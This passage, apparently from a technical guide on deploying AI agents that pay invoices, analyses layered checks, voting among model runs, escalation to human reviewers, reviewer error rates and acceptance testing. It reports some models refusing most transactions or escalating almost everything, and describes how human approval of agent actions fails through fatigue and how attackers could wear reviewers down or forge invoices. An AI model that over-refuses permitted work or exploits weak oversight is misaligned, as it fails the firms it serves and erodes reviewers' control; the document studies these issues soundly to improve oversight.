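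Here m₁ is the share of errors that the first layer misses, and m₂ is the share of the remaining errors that the second layer misses. A firm usually measures the second layer's miss rate on errors in general. Using that rate for m₂ assumes independence, meaning that errors the first layer missed are no harder than average for the second to catch. The calculation also assumes that the checks do not create new errors.

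Two checks can miss exactly the same errors. Suppose 180 of the 200 errors are wrong amounts that any comparison with the purchase order would catch, and the other 20 are wrong items that the agent itself ordered. Two programs that each compare invoices with orders would both miss those 20, because the invoices match the mistaken orders. If the two programs were independent and each missed 10% of errors, only two of the 200 would get past both. A firm would gain more from asking the café that requested the cups whether the order is right than from adding the second program, since the café knows what it requested.

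Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single safeguard can cover everything, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their main example is a care robot, which needs separate checks on its plan, its surroundings and its movements. Information about a payment also arrives in stages. A firm knows what a café asked for at the time of the order, but it learns what was delivered only after delivery, and whether the right supplier received the money only after payment.

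Their safety calculation does not apply directly to payment checks, because it requires all three layers to work, while a payment error is caught if any one check detects it. If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, however the failures are related. If two payment checks each miss 10% of errors, anywhere from zero to 10% of errors could get past both.

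How much a set of checks helps also depends on the model. On Yin's 60 difficult requests, adding the safeguards raised the share of acceptable responses from about 10% to 82% with Claude and from 10% to 87% with MiniMax-M2.7. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which already declined to start most transactions, the share rose only from 57% to 60%. Switching off only the balance check changed the results by less than two percentage points for each model, partly because the agents also looked up the balance themselves. A firm that changes its model should therefore test again how well its checks work.

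The overall rate of 0.2% is a poor measure of the money at stake. In the earlier invoice example, one error in five sent money to a stranger and cost $2,800, while the others cost $50 each. In the same proportions, four of the 20 remaining errors would cost $11,200 in total and the other 16 would cost $800. An approved payee list that stopped those four would remove 93% of the loss, although the firm would still have more than three times as many errors as the overall limit allows. It would make sense to build that check first and then consider whether the limit on refundable errors is too strict.

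### Voting among repeated runs

The other way to reduce errors is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira et al., 2026) reports that this can reduce a 5% error rate to 3.4 defects per million opportunities (DPMO), the Six Sigma target from manufacturing. If that were right, a firm could meet almost any limit on payment errors with cheap models.

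A system from the company Lyzr splits a task into small steps and runs each step five times on models from different companies. Software groups answers with similar meanings and counts each answer as a vote. If no group has at least 60% of the votes, the system adds more runs, up to 13. A model then picks the best answer from the largest group. In one example, the system compared a supplier's invoice for $47,832.15 with a contract. All five runs agreed on the first six steps. On the seventh, one run added up a column wrongly and the others outvoted it. The system found an overcharge of $234.18.

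The calculation treats each run like the toss of a biased coin. If each of n runs is wrong with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least half are wrong is:

P = Σₖ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from n/2 (rounded up) to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are wrong. With five runs and a 5% error rate, the majority is wrong when three, four or five runs are wrong:

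10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or 0.116%

Voting across five runs of a mediocre model would therefore produce fewer errors than a single run of a model with a 1% error rate. This estimate is cautious in one respect, because it counts a failure whenever most of the runs are wrong, even if the wrong runs all give different answers.

The 3.4 DPMO figure is also a calculation. Patel and colleagues describe tests on financial documents, support tickets and contracts, but they say in their appendix that the DPMO figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". They do not report how many steps they tested or how many errors they found. To show by testing that a system makes fewer than 3.4 errors per million steps, they would need about 880,000 consecutive steps without an error.

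The formula does not actually give 3.4 either. The last column of this table adds a small correlation between errors:

| Runs | Reported errors per million | Formula, independent errors | Formula, error correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 | 5,065 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 | 4,031 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4,001 |

With 13 runs, the error rate should be about one per million, which is lower than the paper reports. But that rate applies only if all 13 runs vote every time, and the system normally stops after five. Even if it stopped early only when at least four of the five agreed, four or more would be wrong about 30 times per million. If those runs gave the same wrong answer, the system would accept it without starting more runs.

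One test result suggests that the errors were not independent. About 11% of steps needed extra runs because the vote was too divided. If each run had an independent 5% chance of error, fewer than three of five runs would be right on only 0.1% of steps. Counting every three-to-two split as divided would raise that to about 2%. The software may sometimes have put correct answers into separate groups because their wording differed. Some steps may also have been much harder than others, so that several runs tended to fail on the same step.

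### What a small correlation does

Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. Correlation, written ρ, is zero if one run's error makes another's no more likely, and one if the runs always succeed or fail together. Their formula for the error rate is:

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

It describes runs that share a single outcome in a fraction ρ of cases and are independent in the rest. The reported correlation is 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 after varying the randomness of its answers, and about 0.08 between models from different families.

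At 0.08, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. Adding runs does not reduce it, because a vote cannot correct an error that every run makes. This rate is less than a tenth of the rate for a single run, which a firm might welcome, but it is more than 1,000 times the advertised 3.4 per million.

The paper calls the system robust to correlation because of an algebra mistake. It gives the largest tolerable correlation as:

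(p − 0.0000034) ÷ (p − P)

For 11 runs, Patel and colleagues get about 0.99, which would mean that almost any correlation is acceptable. But rearranging their own formula for the error rate gives:

ρ = (0.0000034 − P) ÷ (p − P)

The printed expression is one minus the largest tolerable correlation, so it gives the share of cases that must be independent. For 13 runs, that correlation is about 0.00005. The reported correlation between model families is about 1,700 times higher. With 11 runs, no correlation is tolerable, because even independent errors would produce 5.8 defects per million.

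The number of wrong majorities could be higher or lower than 4,000. Patel and colleagues call their formula an upper bound, but it describes only one pattern of shared errors. With 13 runs, a 5% error rate and the same correlation between every pair of runs, the majority could be wrong anywhere from 0 to 23,000 times per million. The worst case occurs when errors tend to happen in exactly seven runs at once, just enough to win the vote. The correlation between pairs is therefore not enough to predict how well a vote will work.

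Safety engineers have a simple way to allow for common-cause failures. IEC 61508 uses a beta factor (β), the fraction of a device's failures that also affect its backup. For two similar devices that each fail with probability q, a simplified version is:

probability that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two devices each fail on one demand in 100 and their failures are independent, both would fail on one demand in 10,000. With a beta factor of 10%, meaning that 10% of each device's failures have a shared cause, both fail on about one in 925, and nearly all of those double failures come from the shared cause.

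Engineers estimate β with a checklist in part 6 of the standard, which covers, for example, whether the devices are physically separate, use different technology and are maintained by different people. For a pair of devices, the result is between 0.5% and 5% for controllers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. In the voting formula, ρ plays the same role as β, so the reported 0.08 for different model families is near the worst value for sensors, and the 0.42 for repeated runs of one model is far outside the range. Even the standard's best value, 0.5%, would leave 250 errors per million after a vote among models with a 5% error rate. The standard's figures come from experience with equipment, so they are not suitable as estimates for language models, but they show how rarely engineers assume full independence.

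*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This counts against another assumption in *The Six Sigma Agent*, that wrong runs will usually disagree with each other and split the vote. However, the 60% comes from test questions rather than invoices, and a firm cannot use it as ρ because it is a rate of agreement.

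Bensalem and colleagues argue that switching to different models only partly solves the problem, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer in an agent works from the same plan. When agents process invoices, every run also reads the same document. If a scan has cut off the last digit of an amount, or a criminal has forged the bank details, five models can all read the invoice accurately and still produce the same wrong payment. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

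### Combining a vote with fixed checks

Voting can still help an invoice agent. If each run has a 2% error rate and the runs err independently, a vote among five would leave 0.008% of invoices wrong, within the 0.05% limit. If the runs' errors had a correlation of 0.08, the vote would leave about 0.17% wrong, more than three times the limit. Fixed checks that missed a tenth of those errors would reduce the rate to about 0.017%, compared with 0.2% for the checks alone. At $600 per error, adding the vote to the checks would save about $1.10 per invoice in errors, which is probably far more than four extra runs of a cheap model would cost.

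That estimate assumes the checks still catch nine out of ten errors after the vote, but they might not. A vote mostly removes random slips, such as a wrong digit, and many of those would have failed a fixed check anyway. The errors that remain are more likely to come from a misleading document or a wrong order, so the checks could miss a larger share of them. If they missed 30%, the final error rate would be 0.05%, right at the limit.

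A payment vote also needs two changes to the published design. First, each run should only propose a payment, and ordinary code should send the winning proposal once. Otherwise, five runs could produce five payments. Second, the software should compare payees and amounts exactly. Grouping proposals by similar meaning helps match "$5M" with "$5,000,000", but it could also match two payments whose account numbers differ by one digit.

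## Designing the handover to a person

After its fixed checks, the agent in the invoice example still pays 20 of every 10,000 invoices wrongly, a rate of 0.2%. The sample specification allows five. The firm can close some of that gap by escalating the riskiest payments to a person. The benefit depends on the share of the remaining errors that the firm's escalation rules flag (f) and the share of flagged errors that the reviewer catches (h):

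residual error rate = error rate before escalation × (1 − f × h)

If the rules flag 80% of the errors and reviewers catch 90% of those, the remaining error rate is 0.002 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.00056, or 0.056%. That is 5.6 wrong payments a month, just over the 0.05% limit. The rules would not flag four of these, so even perfect reviewers would only bring the rate down to 0.04%.

The calculation assumes that no one releases the 180 wrong payments that the fixed checks blocked. If reviewers also handle those payments and mistakenly release one in ten, 18 more wrong payments go out, and the firm makes more errors than it did before adding reviewers. Reviewers should therefore be able to correct a blocked payment and resubmit it to the same check, but not release it unchanged.

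### Choosing what to escalate

Six triggers are common, and they find different errors:

| Trigger | Errors it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | The most expensive ones | A criminal can stay just below the threshold |
| Irreversible payment, such as one to a new account | Losses the firm could not recover | Misses errors in payments to known suppliers |
| Failed fixed check | Broken rules | Misses errors that no rule covers |
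| Disagreement between runs | Random slips | Misses errors that every run makes |
| Low model confidence | Cases the model finds difficult | Misses confident errors |
| Request from a customer or supplier | Errors that only the other party can see | Often comes too late, or never |

Ordinary code can apply the first four without relying on the model's judgment. Pan and colleagues recommend writing down when an agent must stop or ask for help, as a firm would for a junior employee, and enforcing those conditions through permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

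Cost determines how much doubt should trigger a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should escalate when its probability of being right falls below

1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

With a $2 review and a $600 error, the threshold is 99.67%, which matches the earlier break-even of one error in 300 invoices. The break-even is one in 1,400 for a payment that might go to a stranger, where an error costs $2,800, and one in 25 for a duplicate that the supplier would refund, where it costs $50. The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers catch only half the errors, a review is worth half as much, and the break-even for a $600 error rises from one in 300 to one in 150.

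A firm should not leave the agent to decide when to escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions about loans, hotel bookings, online comments and films, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at about 53% accuracy, while the smaller GPT-5-nano switched at 91%. Two other models were so cautious that their estimated switching points were above 100%. Changing models could therefore sharply increase a firm's escalation rate even if accuracy stayed the same.

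Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. Further training brought another model to 100%, but only when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made up its own estimates and got about 84% right. Code can reliably compare a probability with a threshold, so the difficult part is estimating the probability.

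The type of invoice can be a good guide to which ones a person should review. In the earlier example of firm A, first invoices from new suppliers made up 5% of all invoices but over 40% of the errors. If the firm also sent reviewers all invoices with credits or part deliveries, they would receive 20% of invoices, containing two-thirds of the errors. These figures are invented, but a firm can calculate its own from past mistakes.

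*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) combined fixed rules with model confidence in an assistant for salespeople who quote prices to business customers. In a simulation with 1,512 decisions, the rules sent 42.5% to a manager because the discount was too large or the profit margin too low. Low confidence sent another 19.5% to the salesperson. The remaining 38% count as automatic, but in 53 of those cases the assistant decided to refer the quote to a manager, so only about a third of all decisions went through without a person looking at them.

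The simulation also contained 49 risky quotes that no rule covered, because the danger came from the next day's costs. The assistant sent 34 of them to a person and missed 15. People had to review 40% of the quotes outside the rules to find those 34. A random 40% would have included about 20, so using confidence to choose quotes for review helped, but not enough to make the remaining quotes safe. Adding a slower model to give a second opinion before quotes reached the salesperson rarely changed a decision and mostly added delay.

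### How well confidence finds the errors

A confidence score is calibrated if the model is right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. It discriminates if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. An agent that reported 98% for every invoice and got 98% right would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a reviewer choose which invoices to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on airline customer service tasks but not on general-assistant tasks.

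The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the same confidence ranking as in the airline tests. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means every success ranks above every failure. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 16 agent systems that audited hospital records and reported their confidence in each answer. The scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and had almost no relationship with accuracy.

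The table below converts AUROC into results for the invoice agent. It assumes that the scores for right and wrong payments follow two bell curves of equal width, and that reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see:

| AUROC | Errors flagged by reviewing the least confident 20% | Residual error rate | Share to review to flag 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 20% | 0.16% | 80% |
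| 0.56 | 26% | 0.15% | 74% |
| 0.71 | 48% | 0.11% | 52% |
| 0.81 | 66% | 0.08% | 34% |
| 0.88 | 79% | 0.06% | 21% |

The firm would need an AUROC of about 0.88 to flag 80% of the errors within the specification's 20% limit on escalation. None of the 16 systems came close. Their scores come from medical questions, so a payment agent might do better, but the errors left after fixed checks could be harder than average to recognise. Confidence alone is unlikely to flag 80% of the errors, so the firm would have to combine it with the other triggers.

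A small difference in how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones has a large effect on staffing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate in the hospital audits, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same 76% target, people would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet's. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no threshold would have worked except one that sent every case to review. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of cases correctly, but no clinician reviewed any. About one in six of the answers that Sonnet's policy accepted without review would still have been wrong.

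A firm can sometimes get a better signal than the model's stated confidence. When Liu and Du used the probabilities their model assigned to each possible answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.016, compared with 0.125 when it stated its confidence as a number. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next word had an AUROC of 0.81 in a simulated online shop, and 0.74 and 0.67 in two text-based games. However, a simple prediction based on how far the agent had got and how much it had written did better in all three. A firm should try such simple signals before paying for a sophisticated one.

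### Why reviewers miss errors

Suppose the rules do flag 16 of the 20 errors by sending 2,000 invoices to reviewers. Only one in 125 of those invoices is wrong, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If invoice reviewers also missed 30%, the residual error rate would be 0.088%.

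Searching an image is different from comparing an invoice with a purchase order, so the 30% may not carry over. But professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It also describes a test of seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also caused more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions may help more than instructions to be careful.

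Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it, makes matters worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Many of them would have rated the image correctly without a suggestion.

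Explanations do not reliably protect people from an AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians which part of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce the loss. Scepticism may not be enough either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Reliance on AI varies between groups, and the same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgement.

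Reviewers' attitudes and workload also affect how many errors they catch. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked AI-generated labels. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected, and participants showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors when reporting them took more work. A payment form that takes one click to approve and five minutes to reject would likewise encourage reviewers to let errors through.

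The largest test of routine approval is an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent and had to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

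Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing these prompts with its checker. The testers also had less to lose than a bookkeeper would, because they were not working on their own projects. But real users did not seem much more careful. They approved 97% of permission prompts, although most of those commands were probably safe. If invoice reviewers caught only 13.6% of the flagged errors, the residual error rate would be 0.18%, barely better than with no reviewers.

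The same experiment shows that a tired reviewer adds little to a good automatic check. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the checker's.

### Human error probabilities and the credit for a reviewer

Safety engineers have estimated human error rates for decades. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives the starting principle that any task has some chance of failure even in the best achievable conditions. Two widely used methods are HEART, which many hazardous industries use, and THERP, which researchers developed for US nuclear power stations. Their standard values include:

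| Task | Chance of error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, practised, fast task that needs little skill | 2% | HEART |
| Fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention | 9% | HEART |
| Complex task that needs understanding and skill | 16% | HEART |
| Checking someone's routine work against written material | 10% | THERP |
| Checking someone's routine work without written material | 20% | THERP |
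| One-off check after a warning that something may be wrong | 5% | THERP |
| Check in which the checker takes a measurement | 1% | THERP |

The THERP values for checkers rest largely on expert judgement, and each could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. Still, the 10% miss rate for a checker with written material matches the invoice example, in which reviewers catch 90% of flagged errors. The last two rows suggest ways to raise that catch rate. If a specific warning raised it to 95%, the residual error rate would be 0.048%, just within the limit. If reviewers looked up the amount and the account number themselves and caught 99%, the residual rate would be about 0.042%.

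HEART adjusts its values for poor working conditions:

chance of error = base value × (1 + (m − 1) × a)

Here m is the largest effect the condition can have, and a is how far the condition applies, from 0 to 1. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through about 25,000 papers to check the multipliers and found 180 with usable error data. Time pressure can multiply errors by about 11, an unfamiliar task by 17, distraction by up to 4 and boredom by about 1.4. A practised approval with a 2% chance of error would therefore go wrong 22% of the time under severe time pressure (a = 1), and 12% of the time if a were 0.5. Performance also varies by a factor of 2.4 over the day and is lowest at around 3 a.m.

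Reviewers can introduce errors too. Of the 2,000 escalated invoices, 1,984 were correct when they arrived. If a reviewer changed one in 1,000 of those to a wrong amount or account, the firm would make about two more wrong payments a month, and the residual error rate would rise from 0.056% to about 0.076%. Any change a reviewer makes should pass the same fixed checks as the agent's work.

Safety analysts give a person limited credit for stopping an accident. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010) requires any protection layer to be independent of the original fault and of the other layers, capable of stopping the event, kept in practice, and proven to work as often as the analysis assumes. Human error is so hard to measure that some companies give no credit for a human response. In the UK, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classifies an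 alarm that reduces risk more than tenfold as part of a safety instrumented system, which must meet stricter requirements.

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors just reaches that tenfold limit. The whole escalation step reduces errors by a factor of only 3.6, because a fifth of them never reach a reviewer. A firm that has not measured its reviewers' performance should assume no more than a tenfold reduction from review, and probably less. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in a US food benefit programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see. At 80%, the final error rate in the invoice example is 0.072%. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice is also not independent, because the agent supplies the facts.

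### Approving every payment or only a few

The obvious way to avoid missing the four unflagged errors is to have a person approve every payment. The following comparison uses the same $2 per review and $600 per error:

| Arrangement, for 10,000 invoices a month | Share of errors seen that reviewers catch | Wrong payments | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | | 20 | $12,000 |
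| Escalate 2,000 | 90% | 5.6 | $7,360 |
| Escalate 2,000 | 70% | 8.8 | $9,280 |
| Approve all | 90% | 2 | $21,200 |
| Approve all | 70% | 6 | $23,600 |
| Approve all | 13.6% | 17.3 | $30,400 |

Reviewing every payment costs $16,000 more a month than reviewing only the escalated ones, and prevents only about three more errors, worth about $2,000 in total, if reviewers are equally careful in both cases. They would probably be less careful when reviewing every payment, because only one in 500 would be wrong, compared with one in 125 among the escalated payments.

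People may also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft favours escalating only uncertain or high-impact actions, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers down deliberately. For example, a criminal could give a finance department dozens of harmless exceptions to review before sending a forged invoice.

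Having a person approve every payment makes sense when the agent's error rate is high or unknown. If an error costs $600 and reviewers catch 90% of errors, a $2 review of every payment pays for itself once more than about one payment in 270 is wrong. A new agent could easily be worse than that, so a firm should start with full approval and relax it as evidence accumulates. It should keep full approval for payments where an error would cost far more than $600, such as the first payment to a new account.

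### Staffing for normal days and for faults

Staffing can fail quickly as an agent hands over more transactions. Suppose a drive-through's voice AI takes 60 orders an hour and hands 20% of them to an employee, who needs 90 seconds for each. Those 12 orders take 18 minutes, so the employee is busy 30% of the time. If the orders handed over arrive at random, those customers wait an average of about 19 seconds for help. If the share handed over doubles to 40%, the average wait is 68 seconds. At 60%, the employee is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is nearly seven minutes.

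If a fault sends every order to the employee, each hour brings 90 minutes of work. One person can take 40 orders an hour, so the queue grows by 20 an hour until customers drive away. The employee also has to hurry, which makes mistakes more likely at a time when nobody else is checking.

A chain could save money by sharing staff between restaurants. Ten such restaurants normally need three people's worth of help, or 4.2 if one of them has a fault, so a team of five could cover them. But if all ten use the same software and an update breaks it, they need 15 people. Sharing staff only helps when restaurants fail independently, so each one still needs someone on site who can take orders.

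Reviewers have more time with invoices, because most can wait several days. At three minutes each, 2,000 escalated invoices take 100 hours a month, about two-thirds of one person's working time. If a fault sent all 10,000 to reviewers, they would need 500 hours, but the firm could bring in other staff or repair the agent before many payments were late. The firm should set a daily limit on escalations, such as twice the normal number, at which the agent starts no new payments. Otherwise reviewers will approve payments faster as the backlog grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

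### What the person sees

A useful handover describes the effect of the payment in plain terms: "Pay $42,000 to an account we have never used; the purchase order is for $4,200." Many systems instead show the technical command. In 31 of the 290 reports about file agents, the approval prompt lacked the information users needed to make an informed decision.

A person who reviews a full record of an agent's steps can still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which people missed small but important errors in the long step-by-step display. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a firm should judge a new review screen by the errors reviewers catch, not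 by whether they like it.

Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that could have revealed the defects. A payment screen can require reviewers to check such evidence by making them open the purchase order and type in the amount before they see the agent's figure. Software then compares the two. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so the firm could reserve it for new accounts and large amounts.

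Ordinary code should produce the numbers in the handover from the firm's records. In Liu and Du's system, a language model writes the manager's briefing, and code checks every number in the briefing against the values the code has calculated. None of 100 briefings and customer replies contained any other number. The check would miss a correct number in the wrong place, such as the quantity where the price should be.

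A reviewer also needs to be able to correct a transaction, not just approve or reject it. The Singapore Consensus describes two kinds of handover in Amazon's agent service. In one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, the agent returns control to the user, who can change the details or add information before anything happens. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has to reject an invoice with one wrong digit, which creates more work and an incentive to approve it anyway.

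### Who holds the payment, and what happens if nobody answers

Only one party should be able to complete a transaction at a time. If a bookkeeper pays an escalated invoice by hand while the agent tries again, the supplier gets paid twice. When the agent escalates an invoice, the software should withdraw the agent's permission to pay it and give the case to a named person. It should also show any earlier payment attempt whose outcome is unknown, because the bookkeeper needs to check with the bank before paying.

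The handover also needs a safe state, which is what happens if nobody responds. The specification could look like this:

| | Supplier invoice | Drive-through order |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Reason for escalation, invoice, purchase order, past payments, earlier attempts | The order so far and the customer's last words |
| Who holds the transaction | A named bookkeeper; the agent cannot pay | The employee with the headset; the AI stops talking |
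| Time to respond | One working day, then a second named person | 15 seconds |
| Safe state | Nothing is paid, and the supplier learns of the delay | The customer orders from staff at the window |
| How it ends | A correction goes through the fixed checks again | The employee reads the order back |

For most payments, the safe default is not to pay. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends this approach, known as failing closed, for software that reads financial documents. A rule that treats silence as approval would release the riskiest payments when staff were busiest. But holding a payment can also do harm, for example if the café chain is about to have its electricity cut off over an unpaid bill. Someone should list such payments in advance and decide who may release them outside office hours.

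Staff lose skill if they only deal with exceptions. After a year, a bookkeeper may have forgotten how to process an ordinary invoice, and a new employee may never have learned. HEART applies an error multiplier of 17 to unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that a sudden return to manual work could go badly. The firm could have staff process 100 randomly chosen invoices a month from start to finish, without seeing the agent's version. If the agent saves $3 per invoice, this would cost about $300 a month. The firm could also switch the agent off for a day twice a year to find out how many invoices staff can still handle.

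## Testing and monitoring whether an agent meets its limit

The sample specification requires 95% confidence that an agent gets fewer than one payment in 2,000 wrong. The simplest evidence is a long run of payments in which careful checking finds no errors. How long the run must be depends only on the limit and the confidence level, so a firm can work out in advance whether the test is practical. A large finance department can test the one-in-2,000 limit in a few weeks, but almost no business could test the Six Sigma target of 3.4 errors per million.

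### How many error-free payments are enough

If an agent gets each payment wrong with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that an agent exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If an agent makes n payments without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate, p, is below about 3/n. This approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

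| Error rate to rule out | Error-free payments needed | Time at 1,000 a month | Time at 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 9 days | 1 day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 months | 9 days |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 6 months | 18 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 3.4 per million | About 881,000 | 73 years | 7 years |

Someone also has to check every payment in the test. At $2 each, 5,990 checks cost about $12,000. That is less than half of one month's savings for the company with 10,000 invoices a month, but four months' savings for the café chain.

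A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.025%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 5,990 payments without a mistake. For a 95% chance of passing, its error rate would have to be about one in 117,000, or 58 times better than the limit. Allowing some errors makes the test fairer but longer:

| Errors allowed | Payments needed to show a rate below 0.05% | Chance that an agent at 0.025% passes |
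|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 | 22% |
| 1 | 9,490 | 31% |
| 5 | 21,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 33,900 | 77% |

The firm has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it restarts the count after every error, a poor agent will eventually pass. An agent exactly at the limit would complete 5,990 consecutive payments without an error after an average of 38,000 payments, less than four months' work at the larger company.

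### Acceptance sampling

Factories judge each batch from a supplier by inspecting a sample, and rarely test the supplier for months before accepting anything. The sampling plans usually come from ISO 2859, the international successor to MIL-STD-105. The buyer chooses an acceptable quality level (AQL), the worst average defect rate it would tolerate over a long series of batches, and the standard gives a sample size and the maximum number of defects allowed in the sample. For a batch of 10,000 with an AQL of 1%, the usual plan is to inspect 200 items and accept the batch if no more than five are defective.

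Any such plan has two risks. The seller's risk is the chance that a good batch fails, and the buyer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes. Engineers show both with a curve that links the true defect rate to the chance of passing. For a plan with sample size n and at most c defects, the curve is:

P(pass) = Σₖ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c

The table gives points on this curve for three plans, if a firm treated a month's payments as a batch:

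| True error rate | 200 checked, up to 5 errors (AQL 1%) | 200 checked, no errors (AQL 0.065%) | 5,990 checked, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Almost 100% | 99% | 74% |
| 0.05% | Almost 100% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.5% | Almost 100% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 98% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 3% | 44% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

An accepted batch can have a higher defect rate than the AQL. With an AQL of 1%, a batch with 3% defects passes almost half the time. The plan mainly protects the seller of a good batch, and the buyer relies on repeated rejections to put pressure on a bad seller. A vendor could advertise that its agent passed inspection at an AQL of 0.065% after checking only 200 payments. An agent with ten times the permitted error rate would pass that test more than a third of the time. For payments, a firm should set the buyer's risk first, as the specification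 does by requiring 95% confidence.

### Related errors and mistaken judgments

The calculations so far treat every payment as separate evidence, but invoices with the same layout tend to go wrong together. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of payments in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 17,400 payments instead of 5,990. This is close to the worst case for a test with no errors. If the related errors tend to be spread differently, the true factor could be much lower.

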